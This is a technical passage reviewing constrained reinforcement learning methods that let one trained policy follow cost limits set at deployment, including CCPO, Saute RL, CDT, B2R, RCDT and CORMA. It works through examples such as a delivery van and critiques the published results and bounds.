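Apart from FISOR and FOCAL, most of the methods described so far take one value of d at the start of training and return a policy for that value. A designer may instead want zero-shot threshold adaptation, where one trained policy can be used at a threshold chosen at deployment, without retraining. Several separate features of primal-dual training are obstacles to this, and changing one does not remove the others.

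### What ties a policy to one limit

In the standard loop, the policy network does not receive the threshold d as an input. The threshold affects training only through the multiplier λ, which the deployed policy does not use, so a user who wants a different limit has nothing to adjust. Adding d to the network's inputs is easy, but the network can learn to use it only if training covers several values. If d is 25 in every training episode, the data contain no information about how behaviour should differ at 50.

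The best policy and the optimal multiplier also change with d. Storing the multiplier would not solve the problem, because in the three-speed example, λ = 0.1 is correct for every limit between 0 and 40, but each limit needs a different mix.

Critics cause another difficulty because they predict reward and cost only for the current policy. Suppose the van from the linear programming example trains with d = 0. The best policy takes the main road, for a reward of 5, and we can assume it would drive slowly if it entered the crowded street. Its critics therefore predict a reward of 4 and a cost of 0 for turning into the street. If the user raises the limit to 5 and uses these critics to choose at the junction, turning still has a lower predicted reward than the main road. But the best policy for the new limit turns half the time and drives fast, for an average reward of 7. To find it, the algorithm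 first has to change the behaviour in the street and then correct the prediction at the junction. In a long task, such corrections have to spread back through many steps.

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* that a critic trained on the combined reward r − λc adapts slowly to a large change in λ, because its estimates have to change throughout. With separate critics for reward and cost, the agent can wait to apply λ until it chooses an action. Their method, SafeDSR, trains one network to predict features of the future and uses simple weights to convert these features into reward and cost. If an obstacle moves, SafeDSR can learn new cost weights without retraining the whole network. However, the predicted features depend on the policy, so they go out of date when a new limit requires different behaviour.

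### Whether a moving limit makes λ unstable

In the paper that introduced the Constrained Decision Transformer, an offline method covered in the next section, Liu and colleagues also argue for fixing the threshold because moving it during training could make the multipliers unstable and cause learning to diverge. They do not test this claim in the main text, and their data collection suggests that gradual changes can work. To log a wide range of costs and rewards, they trained agents with the PID Lagrangian method while slowly raising its threshold. Training remained stable enough to produce the data, but this does not show that the agents met each limit promptly, since a useful log only needs variety.

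The three-speed example does not support a general claim of divergence either. Suppose the limit rises from 20 to 70 while the agent alternates between slow and medium, with η = 0.001 and λ at 0.11. The next two updates take λ to 0.04 and then 0.01, after which the agent alternates between medium and fast, at an average cost of 70. If the limit returns to 20 when λ is 0.01, the agent drives fast once more and then resumes its old cycle.

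A neural network takes longer to respond. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) recorded the delay in a small problem with a constant threshold. After about 382,000 updates, a multiplier passed the value at which the agent should have changed its behaviour, but the policy changed only after about 390,000. Meanwhile the multiplier kept growing, which made the temporary violation larger. A big change in the threshold could cause the same problem on a larger scale, because the multiplier may have further to move and the policy may have more to relearn.

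Theory also shows that primal-dual learning can cope with some changes. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, allow the threshold, rewards, costs and transition probabilities to vary from one episode to the next. The agent knows the current threshold but has to learn the rest. At regular intervals, the algorithm resets its policy to choose all actions with equal probability, and it estimates values from recent episodes only. For small tables of states and actions, if every episode's problem has a Slater margin of at least ξ, the bounds on lost reward and violation per episode are proportional to

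(1/ξ) (B/M)^{1/3},

up to logarithms. M is the number of episodes, and B measures the total change over all of them, including changes in the optimal policy. If the threshold switches only occasionally, B/M becomes small over a long run. If the optimal policy changes substantially in every episode, B grows as fast as M and the bound never shrinks.

The bound is informative only after a very long run. In a problem with 20 states, five actions, five steps per episode and a margin of 1, suppose only the threshold changes, ten times in all. If we ignore constants and logarithms and allow for the largest possible change in the optimal policy, the bound falls below 5, the largest violation an episode can have, only after about 280 million episodes. The bound also lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. The designer must know in advance how much the problem will change. Resetting the policy to random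 actions may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in a van on the road.

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) studies thresholds that the agent does not know, such as the safe dose of a new drug. In its model, the agent sees a noisy reading of the threshold whenever it takes an action. The paper's algorithm, SPOT, averages recent readings for each state and action and uses that average in the multiplier update. The designer can err on the strict or the lenient side, by a margin that halves when the number of readings quadruples. Over T episodes, the lost reward and the violation each grow no faster than about √T, the same rate as with a known threshold.

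Zuo and He conclude that strict estimates reduce violations but also lower reward. This is plausible, but their upper bounds on violation grow at the same rate for both choices, so the bounds alone do not establish it. SPOT may also respond slowly if the threshold moves, because it averages over a fixed share of all episodes so far. If that share is one half, readings from before a change at episode 100,000 still affect the estimate until episode 200,000. The theorem on the estimate's accuracy assumes that the expected value of the threshold readings does not change, so it does not cover this delay.

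Both algorithms need more training after the limit changes. A user who needs a new limit to apply in the next episode would need a policy already trained to respond to such changes.

### The price of using the wrong limit

A policy used at the wrong limit either earns less reward than it could or exceeds the limit. In the three-speed example, the best policy for d = 20 earns 6 at a cost of 20. If the user relaxes the limit to 70, this policy is still safe, but a reward of 9 is now possible. The best policy for d = 70 mixes medium and fast equally. If the user tightens the limit to 20, that policy's cost is still 70, which is 50 over the limit.

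If the limit is loosened after training, the multiplier from training gives an upper bound on the reward lost by keeping the old policy. At d = 20 the multiplier is 0.1, so raising the limit by 50 can add at most 5 to the reward, and the actual gain is 3. If the optimal multiplier is 0, retraining for a looser limit would bring no benefit. There is no similar reassurance for a stricter limit. If the old policy used its whole allowance, it exceeds the new limit by the full difference between the old and new limits.

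A user who has stored policies for both limits can meet intermediate limits without more training. For a limit of 45, the user picks one of the two policies at random before each episode. The average cost is then 45 and the average reward is 7.5, compared with 8.17 for the best policy at that limit. The mixture meets the intermediate limit if both stored policies meet their own. But this method cannot produce a policy for a limit of 10, and at a limit of 45, half of the episodes use the policy whose average cost is 70.

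### Putting the remaining budget in the state

The policy can also receive the remaining budget as part of the state, tracked with the bookkeeping formula from the first section. *Saute RL* (2022) trains an agent this way. Because the starting state includes the full budget, the algorithm can draw a different budget for each training episode, and the user can set the budget at deployment. In the paper's experiments, the agent learned safe policies for all the budgets at the same time. The critic can also learn to make predictions for all of them, because the remaining budget is one of its inputs.

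*Saute RL* requires the total cost to stay within the budget with probability one, not just on average. In the three-speed example, this rules out any speed that costs more than the budget, so even a perfect agent would earn 4 instead of 6 at d = 20 and 8 instead of 9 at d = 70. The paper acknowledges that this rule can be too strict for some applications and that the method does not prevent violations during training.

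*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* extends the approach to average limits and changes the budget while the agent learns. One version adjusts the budget with a PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative term), and the other chooses it with a reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper claims that such schedules can reduce violations during training when the limit must hold with probability one. If so, moving the limit can help, provided the policy receives the current budget as an input.

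Girstl and colleagues credit Carrara and co-authors (2019) with an earlier adjustable-budget approach, the Budgeted Markov Decision Process, in which the user can change the budget without retraining as long as the cost function stays the same.

### Giving the policy the multiplier

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the policy λ as an input instead of d. Their algorithm trains one network to maximise the penalised reward, r − λc, for randomly drawn values of λ. At deployment, the agent starts with λ = 0. At fixed intervals, it updates λ by the usual multiplier rule, using its average cost since the previous update. The threshold appears only in this update, so in principle a user can change it while the agent is running, without changing the network's parameters.

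Calvo-Fullana and colleagues designed the method for problems where no fixed multiplier leads reliably to an optimal policy. In their example, an agent moves between three rooms. From the central room it must go to one of two side rooms, where it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each side room and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. The agent solves the problem exactly by choosing each available move with probability one half.

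With fixed multipliers, an ordinary agent does not find this solution. The agent earns 1 per step in the centre, and each side room's multiplier acts as a reward for being there. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the centre as often as possible and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the side rooms. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that side room for ever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the rewards do not favour any policy over another.

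The proposed method uses the switching that causes trouble during ordinary training. When the agent has spent too little time in one side room, that room's multiplier grows until the agent goes there and stays. As the agent makes up the shortfall, the multiplier falls. Each multiplier therefore tracks how far the agent is behind on one requirement. The paper proves that the agent's long-run average meets every constraint with probability one, and that its expected reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest difference between the cost of a step and the threshold. The proof assumes that the policy is optimal for each λ and that some policy meets every constraint with a margin.

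In the three-speed example, we can treat each episode as one step. At d = 20, B is 80, so a step size of 0.0001 guarantees a reward within 0.32 of the optimum. A small step size also makes the agent slow to respond to a new limit. Adding up the updates shows that, if λ never reaches zero, the total cost above the new limit during the change is

(new λ − old λ) / η.

When the limit drops from 70 to 20, the multiplier has to rise from about 1/30 to 0.1. With η = 0.0001, the agent exceeds its new limit by about 667 units in total, the equivalent of 33 episodes at medium speed. With η = 0.001, the excess is only about 67, but the agent could lose up to 3.2 in reward under the theorem's bound. The long-run guarantee does not reflect the temporary excess because the excess eventually stops affecting the average.

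In a larger test, an agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions respectively. All 100 runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the four requirements. The test had no separate reward to maximise, so it showed only that the agent could satisfy the constraints. The method also needs accurate cost readings after deployment, since λ cannot adjust for a near miss that the van fails to record.

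### CCPO: a policy that takes the threshold itself

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces CCPO, an algorithm that trains a policy π(a | s, d) to take the requested limit d as an input along with the state s. CCPO collects data at only a few limits, so it has to estimate the value of actions at the limits in between and train the policy for them.

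For the first task, CCPO uses critics of the form

Q_c(s, a | d) = ψ_c(s, a) · z_c(d),

and a similar formula for reward. ψ_c(s, a) is a list of numbers that describes the state and action, and z_c(d) is an equally long list of weights that depends only on the limit. The critic multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. It can therefore learn one description of a state and action from data collected at every limit, and only the weights have to generalise to new values of d.

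Suppose the van has to leave the depot before it chooses one of the three speeds. Under the best policy for each limit d up to 100, the van's future cost at the depot equals d. A critic trained at limits of 20, 40 and 60 can therefore predict the cost correctly at other limits in this range by extending a straight line. The future rewards at the three training limits are 6, 8 and 8.67. A quadratic curve through these points predicts 7.17 at d = 30 and 4.5 at d = 10, where the true values are 7 and 5. The quadratic is wrong because the true reward curve has a kink at d = 40, which a smooth curve cannot reproduce.

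The theory behind CCPO assumes that each weight is a polynomial in d plus a random error. Under this assumption, Yao and colleagues bound both the critics' error at limits between the training limits and the policy's violation by the same expression. The bound shrinks as more evenly spaced training limits are used. The main experiments use only three, so the bound gives little assurance about them.

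For the second task, CCPO computes a target policy q for each limit d. It solves

maximise the average of Q_r(s, a | d) under q

subject to the average of Q_c(s, a | d) ≤ d and KL(q, π_old) ≤ δ,

where π_old is the current policy and δ limits how far the target can move from it. The solution is

q(a | s, d) ∝ π_old(a | s, d) exp([Q_r(s, a | d) − λQ_c(s, a | d)] / τ).

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier for cost, and the temperature τ is the multiplier for the limit on change. CCPO finds both by solving a convex dual problem. It calculates them from the critics separately for each cost limit, whereas the ordinary loop carries a single λ from one update to the next.

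In the three-speed example, suppose that the current policy chooses all three speeds equally often and that τ is 2. The same predictions of reward and cost then give a different target policy for each limit:

| Limit d | λ | Slow | Medium | Fast | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.115 | 55% | 41% | 4% | 5.9 | 20 |
| 70 | 0.020 | 8% | 37% | 55% | 8.8 | 70 |

The best possible rewards are 6 and 9, so little is lost here. The exponential formula also avoids the problem of ties, because it gives actions with similar scores similar probabilities instead of switching between them.

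Finally, CCPO trains the policy network to imitate these targets for many values of d, including values at which the agent never collected data. At deployment, the user supplies d and the network outputs actions without calculating a multiplier.

### How CCPO compared with simpler methods

Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on five tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym. They collected data at limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested CCPO at limits from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. They compared it with two kinds of baseline. The first adds d to the state and trains at the same three limits with SAC-Lagrangian or DDPG-Lagrangian, both off-policy methods. The second trains a separate policy for each of the three limits with PPO-Lagrangian or TRPO-Lagrangian, then combines the two policies whose limits are nearest to the requested one. TRPO is the trust-region algorithm that CPO extends.

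The first number in each cell below is the average reward, and the second is the average violation, defined as the cost above the limit, or zero if the cost is within it. Each result comes from five training runs with 50 test episodes each.

| Task | CCPO | SAC-Lag with d | DDPG-Lag with d | Combined PPO-Lag | Combined TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 711 / 0.59 | 774 / 5.32 | 763 / 2.81 | 638 / 3.11 | 699 / 4.50 |
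| Car-Circle | 406 / 1.60 | 332 / 12.18 | 449 / 14.48 | 440 / 9.09 | 461 / 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 631 / 0.32 | 694 / 13.24 | 735 / 19.62 | 393 / 0.45 | 381 / 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 459 / 0.23 | 356 / 8.66 | 245 / 11.33 | 399 / 9.46 | 462 / 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 661 / 3.13 | 616 / 8.47 | 595 / 23.69 | 636 / 5.16 | 630 / 0.22 |

CCPO had the lowest average violation on four of the five tasks. Simply adding the threshold to the state worked much less well. On Drone-Circle, SAC-Lagrangian's average violation was 13.24 over all limits and 14.97 over those it had not trained on. These figures are so close that it must have broken some of its training limits too, which means that failure to generalise to new limits does not fully explain its poor result.

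Combining policies had mixed results. On Ant-Run, the TRPO version had a violation of 0.22, compared with 3.13 for CCPO, and earned 5 per cent less reward. It was therefore the better method by the paper's own criterion, which puts safety first. At the unseen limits, its violation was 0.03. Yao and colleagues nonetheless write that combined policies can hardly handle Ant-Run, which is inconsistent with their own table. On Drone-Circle, the PPO version was also slightly safer than CCPO at the unseen limits (0.21 against 0.47), but it earned much less reward.

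Some of the baseline's failures may come from how it combines policies. It appears to average the two policies' actions at every step, and it allows negative weights for limits outside the trained range. If one policy passes a parked lorry on the left and the other on the right, their average action may steer straight into it. Choosing one policy for the whole episode, as described above, avoids this problem for intermediate limits. It would be a stronger baseline to compare CCPO against wherever the stored policies meet their own limits.

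In a second comparison, the TRPO method used six trained policies instead of three. Its average violation over four tasks fell from 16.72 to 12.49, while CCPO, trained with three limits, averaged 0.69. Yao and colleagues conclude that CCPO is at least twice as efficient in the number of training limits. But the comparison leaves out Ant-Run, the one task on which the TRPO method was safer. On Car-Circle, the TRPO method's violation rose from 7.84 to 11.90 with the additional policies.

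Yao and colleagues tested the two parts of CCPO by removing them one at a time. Without the decomposed critics, the violation on Drone-Circle rose from 0.32 to 8.67, and the reward fell from 631 to 426. Without the target policies, the violation rose to 2.36 and the reward fell to 521. The decomposition seems to contribute more to safety on this task than the target policies do. On Ball-Circle, removing the decomposition left the violation almost unchanged, at 0.60.

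Some of the published averages do not match the list of test limits. Ten of the 13 limits from 10 to 70 were not used in training. On Ball-Circle, CCPO's average violation over those ten is 0.83, so its average over all 13 should be at least 0.64, but the paper reports 0.59. The averages may cover fewer limits than the paper lists. This discrepancy does not change the large differences between methods, but it makes the small ones harder to interpret.

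Yao and colleagues describe CCPO as the first successful online method to adapt safely to unseen thresholds without retraining. This claim is doubtful, because Budgeted Markov Decision Processes already allowed a variable budget, and *Saute RL* reported safe behaviour across budgets in 2022, under a stricter constraint. CCPO's clearer contribution is a method for average limits that needs data from only a few of them. It takes more computation than an ordinary primal-dual method, because it solves an optimisation problem for every limit it trains the policy to meet.

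### When retraining is enough

If a regulation fixes the limit for years, a designer has little reason to train a policy for every value between 10 and 70. Retraining once after a rule change may take less work than developing and testing a more complicated method. A network trained for one limit can also devote all its capacity to that limit. When an operator needs only two or three settings, storing a separate policy for each is reasonable, and the Ant-Run result suggests it can also be safe.

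Retraining is less practical when the right limit depends on the situation. Yao and colleagues give the example of a car that moves between an empty motorway and a crowded city. The limit would have to change during the drive, when there is no time to retrain.

An adjustable threshold can help even under a fixed rule, because trained policies often miss their targets. Suppose the rule sets a limit of 25 and an adjustable policy consistently exceeds the requested limit by 30 per cent. An operator who measures this error can request a limit of 19 and get an average cost of just under 25. With a policy trained for a single threshold, the designer would have to guess a stricter limit, retrain and measure again.

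This correction works only if lowering the requested limit reliably lowers the cost, so the designer still has to test each setting that operators may use. An operator under pressure to finish deliveries could also raise the limit, a risk that a policy with a single limit does not have. Where the law sets the limit, the system would need a cap on the values it accepts.

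## Trajectory models that take the threshold as an input, 2023 to 2026

CCPO learns to follow different thresholds by collecting new episodes at several of them. An offline learner cannot collect new episodes, but it can learn how agents behave at many levels of cost from a log that contains both careful and reckless episodes. Since 2023, researchers have trained sequence models, the type of network behind large language models, to imitate such logs. The user chooses the reward and cost, and the model imitates episodes with that reward and cost.

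### Asking for a reward and a cost

The approach began with the Decision Transformer (Chen and co-authors, 2021), which deals only with reward. For every step of a logged episode, it computes the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. The network learns to predict the logged action from the most recent states, actions and rewards-to-go. It needs no critic, so it avoids the errors that arise when a critic evaluates actions missing from the log.

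The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds the cost-to-go, computed in the same way as the reward-to-go. Suppose that between noon and the end of a logged shift, a van driver earned 40 units of reward and had three unsafe events. The model learns to predict the driver's action at noon from the situation, a reward-to-go of 40 and a cost-to-go of 3.

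During deployment the future is unknown, so the user supplies both numbers at the start. After each step, the system subtracts what has just happened:

R_{t+1} = R_t − r_t and C_{t+1} = C_t − c_t.

If the user asks for a reward of 80 and a cost of 10, and the van has earned 30 with four unsafe events by noon, its remaining targets are a reward of 50 and a cost of 6. The cost target is the undiscounted remaining budget from the first section. Training uses no multiplier or fixed threshold, so the user can change the limit by changing one input.

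The countdown needs immediate and accurate feedback on cost, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. Another problem is that the remaining cost becomes negative once the van exceeds the threshold. Costs in the log are never negative, so the model then receives an input unlike any in its training data, just when caution matters most.

CDT outputs a bell curve over actions instead of a single action, and training includes a bonus for keeping this curve wide. Liu and colleagues argue that randomness limits the damage from misjudging an unfamiliar action. In their example, two logged actions are safe, and a third that is missing from the log looks best but has a cost of 10. A deterministic policy always takes the third action, while a random policy that takes it half the time has an average cost of 5. But if the policy's first choice is safe, extra randomness can only add risk.

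### The log's Pareto frontier

The user can ask for more than the log supports. To describe what it does support, Liu and colleagues define its Pareto frontier,

PF(d) = the highest total reward of any logged episode whose total cost is at most d.

This resembles V*(d), the highest expected reward within the limit, but describes single episodes instead of policies. If the log contains one episode at each of the three speeds from the linear programming section, PF(20) is 4, while V*(20) is 6, because no single episode mixes slow and medium. The frontier can also be too high, because a reckless driver who happens to have no accidents produces an episode with high reward and low cost that no policy could reliably repeat. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that some policy can reproduce every logged episode, which makes PF(d) a lower bound on the best achievable reward.

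They also compare the frontier with the highest reward among episodes with a cost of d or more. If the frontier is higher, the most rewarding behaviour in the log is already safe, and an ordinary offline algorithm may succeed without a constraint. They tested this on two tasks by deleting the most rewarding episodes that broke the limit. The average normalised cost of a plain Decision Transformer fell from 3.58 to 0.97, and its reward hardly changed.

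The harder case is a log in which unsafe episodes earn more. Suppose it contains careful shifts, with a reward of 80 and a cost of 10, and fast shifts, with a reward of 120 and a cost of 50. If the user asks for a reward of 120 at a cost of 20, the model might imitate either kind. CDT settles such conflicts by adding relabelled episodes to the log before training:

1. Draw a cost d at random from the range in the log, and a reward above anything that the log achieves at that cost.
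2. Find the most rewarding logged episode with a cost of at most d.
3. Copy that episode, and raise all its rewards-to-go and costs-to-go by constant amounts so that they start at the values drawn in step 1.

In the example, the copy is a careful shift with 40 added to every reward-to-go and 10 to every cost-to-go. The model thus learns to drive carefully when given an impossible request, so the cost target takes priority over the reward target.

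A reckless episode that got lucky could distort this step, because many impossible requests would then lead to the same reckless behaviour. To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues copy from a range of safe episodes near the frontier. When they mislabelled up to 2 per cent of the high-cost episodes in one log as safe and rewarding, this version's normalised cost still stayed at or below 0.86.

The relabelling was essential. The next table shows averages over five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a limit of 10. A reward of 100 matches the best logged episode.

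| Method | Reward | Normalised cost | Safe tasks, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 |
| CDT without relabelled episodes | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 |
| CDT without the bonus for randomness | 82.5 | 0.74 | 4 |
| CDT with a deterministic policy | 86.0 | 4.55 | 1 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost input | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 |

Adding a cost input alone to the Decision Transformer did not produce a safe policy on any task. The deterministic version's average cost exaggerates the benefit of randomness because it includes a cost of 17.53 on one task, Car-Run. Its average on the other four tasks is 1.30.

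### Changing the limit after training

Liu and colleagues then held the requested reward constant and varied the requested cost, without retraining. In their graphs, CDT's actual cost rises with the requested cost but stays below it, and levels off once the request exceeds the highest cost in the log. A simpler imitation policy took the current state and the episode's total cost as inputs. Its cost tracked the requested cost to some extent within the logged range. Above that range, its cost rose sharply on Car-Run, and its reward fell on the other tasks.

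CDT did less well in a wider test. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 34 of the 38 tasks in the DSRL benchmark. They trained one model per task and used it at all three of the benchmark's cost limits. CDT was safe, with an average normalised cost of at most 1, on 23 tasks, including seven of the eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym, the simulator in the original paper. It was safe on nine of the 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and on CarCircle2 its cost was 3.45 times the limit.

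Lin and co-authors presented TREBI at the same 2023 conference as CDT, and also designed it for limits chosen at deployment. TREBI plans ahead instead of directly predicting an action. It trains a diffusion model on logged episodes. During deployment, it generates possible continuations, steering them towards high reward and a total cost within the remaining budget, then carries out the first action and plans again. The budget is applied during planning, so changing it should not require retraining the diffusion model. The method still has to predict the cost of its plans correctly, and repeated generation makes it slower than a policy that outputs an action directly.

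### A ceiling treated as a target

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that CDT treats reward and cost alike, as two totals to match. A cost limit is a ceiling, and any cost below it is acceptable, whereas a reward target is a goal that the policy may fall short of. A user who enters a limit of 40 wants at most 40 unsafe events, but the model learned how to respond to that input mainly from episodes that had exactly 40.

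This also wastes data. Suppose 900 logged episodes have a cost below 20, but only ten have a cost between 19 and 20. Apart from the relabelled copies, a model with a target of 20 has only those ten close examples. Those ten may not be good examples, since the most rewarding safe behaviour can have a much lower cost. Su and colleagues illustrate the risk with a simulated car that incurs a cost above a speed of 10. A model trained only on driving at exactly that speed kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit, while one trained on a range of safe speeds drove smoothly.

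Their method, Boundary-to-Region (B2R), deletes every episode whose cost exceeds the limit d, then shifts the costs-to-go of the rest:

new cost-to-go = old cost-to-go + d − total cost of the episode.

With d = 20, an episode that cost 5 now starts with a budget of 20 and ends with 15 left. Every remaining episode starts with the same budget, so the model can learn from all of them what to do with a budget of 20. CDT's relabelling performs a similar shift, but only for requests whose reward cannot be achieved. B2R also encodes the relative positions of steps in the sequence, which Su and colleagues consider better suited to a budget that falls step by step.

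After the shift, the cost input is d minus the cost so far, so it no longer contains any information about what the logged driver did later. The model cannot use it to choose between careful and reckless behaviour, and safety therefore has to come from deleting the unsafe episodes.

Su and colleagues report that B2R met the limit on 35 of 38 tasks, with better rewards than earlier methods. But deleting whole episodes is so strict that only slow episodes remain in the three-speed example with d = 20, so B2R, like CPQ, would always choose slow.

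B2R is also less flexible than CDT. The published algorithm uses one value of d to delete and shift episodes, so every training episode starts with the same budget. The model is therefore not trained to handle different starting budgets, although Bai and colleagues cite B2R as evidence that sequence models can serve several limits without retraining. A user who lowered the starting budget from 20 to 10 would be relying on what the model learned from episodes that had already used half of their budget.

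### How closely a model can follow its targets

Even with unlimited data, imitation can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose half of the logged drivers wait behind a cyclist, for a reward of 8 and no cost. The other half overtake, for a reward of 10, but one time in ten they also incur a cost of 50. If the user asks for a reward of 10 and a cost of 0, in every matching episode the driver overtook and happened to incur no cost. The model therefore always overtakes, at an average cost of 5.

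Bai and colleagues give a bound on such errors for an ideal CDT, with unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy. The difference between the requested and actual averages is at most of order

ε (1/α + 2) H².

H is the number of steps in an episode. ε is the largest probability, at any step, that the reward, cost or next state differs from its usual value for that state and action. α measures coverage. From every starting state, the drivers who produced the log must have had a probability of at least α of ending with exactly the requested reward and cost. The theorem also requires the targets to count down consistently, as CDT's do.

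Two kinds of error contribute to the bound. The first comes from unusual events in the new episode, which occur with probability at most εH. They can change the total by at most H if no step counts for more than 1, which gives εH². The second comes from unusual events in the log, which distort what the model learns about which actions lead to the target. If few logged episodes reached the target, a large share of those may have done so by luck, so this part of the bound contains a factor of 1/α.

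As printed, the cost inequality bounds the requested cost minus the actual cost. It therefore limits how far the cost can fall below the target, but safety depends on how far the cost can rise above it. In the overtaking example, the difference is 0 − 5 = −5, and more dangerous overtaking would only make it more negative, so the inequality would still hold. The appendix proves only the reward inequality and states that the cost proof is analogous. But the same argument also works for the absolute difference between target and outcome, so the overshoot has a bound of the same form. For overtaking, with H = 1, ε = 0.1, α = 0.45 and costs of up to 50, this bound is about 21 if the unspecified constant is 1, compared with an actual overshoot of 5.

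The bound is weak for longer tasks. With 200 steps, ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.1, it allows an error of 48 unsafe events, again with a constant of 1. A more basic problem is that α requires an exact match. A robot's total reward usually varies continuously, so the probability of any exact value is zero and the bound is infinite. The result is less useful as a safety guarantee than as an explanation of why it is risky to request rare combinations of high reward and low cost.

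### RCDT: adding a multiplier to imitation

Bai and colleagues conclude that requesting a good outcome is not enough, and that training should favour good episodes. Their method, the Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer (RCDT), keeps CDT's inputs and countdown but changes its training objective. The policy minimises

−W(τ) log π(a | inputs) − ηQ_r(s, â) + λQ_c(s, â),

averaged over the log. Here a is the logged action in episode τ, and â is an action drawn from the current policy.

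**The trajectory weight, W,** makes some episodes count more than others in the imitation term. With constants k₁ and k₂ and a reference cost c₀, it is

W(τ) = exp(k₁R) / (1 + exp(k₂(C − c₀))),

where R and C are the episode's total reward and cost. The weight grows with reward and shrinks as the cost rises past c₀. Take c₀ = 20, k₁ = 0.01 and k₂ = 0.1. A careful shift, with a reward of 80 and a cost of 10, then has about ten times the weight of a fast shift, with a reward of 120 and a cost of 50. If k₁ is 0.1 instead, the fast shift has about 3.5 times the weight of the careful one. The formula therefore favours safe episodes only if the designer chooses suitable constants.

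**The value term, ηQ_r,** uses a reward critic to push the policy towards actions with higher predicted reward. Pure imitation tends to reproduce whole episodes from the log, while a critic can help the policy combine a good start from one episode with a good finish from another. But critics bring back the estimation errors that CDT was meant to avoid.

**The cost penalty, λQ_c,** relies on a second critic, and λ follows the familiar dual update:

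λ ← [λ + β(average Q_c − d₀)]₊.

The reference threshold d₀ is 10 in all the experiments, although the tests use limits of up to 80. Bai and colleagues describe d₀ as a reference level for training and λ as an adaptive penalty, not an exact Lagrange multiplier. The optimal multiplier depends on the limit, but RCDT uses a single λ for every requested limit.

The penalty can also conflict with the cost input. Suppose the policy follows its targets perfectly and the critic's average prediction is 30. With the published step size of 0.0003, λ then rises by 0.006 at every iteration, including for inputs that specify a looser limit, until the policy brings the average down to 10. The imitation term counteracts this, so the policy can still respond to the requested limit, but training still uses a fixed threshold.

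### What the RCDT experiments support

The table gives the average normalised reward and then the average normalised cost that Bai and colleagues report. TraC, a 2025 method, learns to imitate desirable episodes and avoid undesirable ones. It needs a new training run for each limit, while the other three methods each use one model for all three limits.

| Method | Safe tasks, of 34 | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
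|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 28 | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| TraC | 30 | 0.46 / 0.93 | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| CDT | 23 | 0.55 / 1.09 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.40 / 0.95 |
| RCDT | 29 | 0.59 / 0.95 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.71 |

RCDT improves on CDT in reward and cost in all three simulators, with the largest gain in reward on the MetaDrive driving tasks. It is safe on one fewer task than TraC but achieves a higher average reward, without retraining. It exceeds the cost limit on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on AntCircle. On CarCircle1, its cost is 2.14, higher than CDT's 1.78.

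The comparison leaves out the four tasks in which a robot presses buttons among obstacles, including CarButton2, where CPQ failed badly. Bai and colleagues also tuned the strength of the value term separately for each task, while CDT used the settings recommended in its published code.

Averaging each score over the benchmark's three limits is a more serious problem for judging adaptation, because it can hide a failure at the strictest limit. RCDT scores 0.95 on two Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, BallCircle and DroneCircle, but could have done so while breaking the limit of 10 on both. The averages show that one model can do well over a range of limits, but not that its cost follows each requested limit.

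Bai and colleagues also tested RCDT with parts removed on three speed-limited robots. On Hopper, CDT had a reward of 0.61 at a normalised cost of 0.22. Adding the weights and the value term raised these to 0.80 and 0.54, and adding the cost penalty then lowered the cost to 0.45 with no loss of reward. On Swimmer, the penalty reduced the cost from 0.82 to 0.46, again at the same reward. Every version, including CDT, was safe on these robots, so this test does not show which part prevents violations on harder tasks. CarPush2 would have been more informative, because CDT's cost there was 2.22 and RCDT's was 0.98.

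Poorer logs gave mixed results. After Bai and colleagues deleted the 40 per cent of HalfCheetah episodes with the highest reward, CDT and RCDT earned the same reward, but CDT's cost was 1.64 and RCDT's was 0.75. On Swimmer, after the same deletion, both methods were safe, but CDT earned a reward of 0.63 and RCDT only 0.43.

### CORMA: several limits at once

A delivery company may want separate limits on collisions, speeding and driving too slowly. A sequence model can take a cost-to-go for each limit, but this makes the input longer, and the requested reward has to be compatible with every limit. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems.

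A transformer compares every item in its input with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the input's length. Going from one constraint to three increases the number of items per step from four to six, which multiplies the comparisons by 2.25. CORMA replaces the transformer with Mamba, a sequence model that carries forward a running summary, so its computation grows in proportion to the length. In tests by Ni and colleagues, CORMA took 5 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 8 for CDT.

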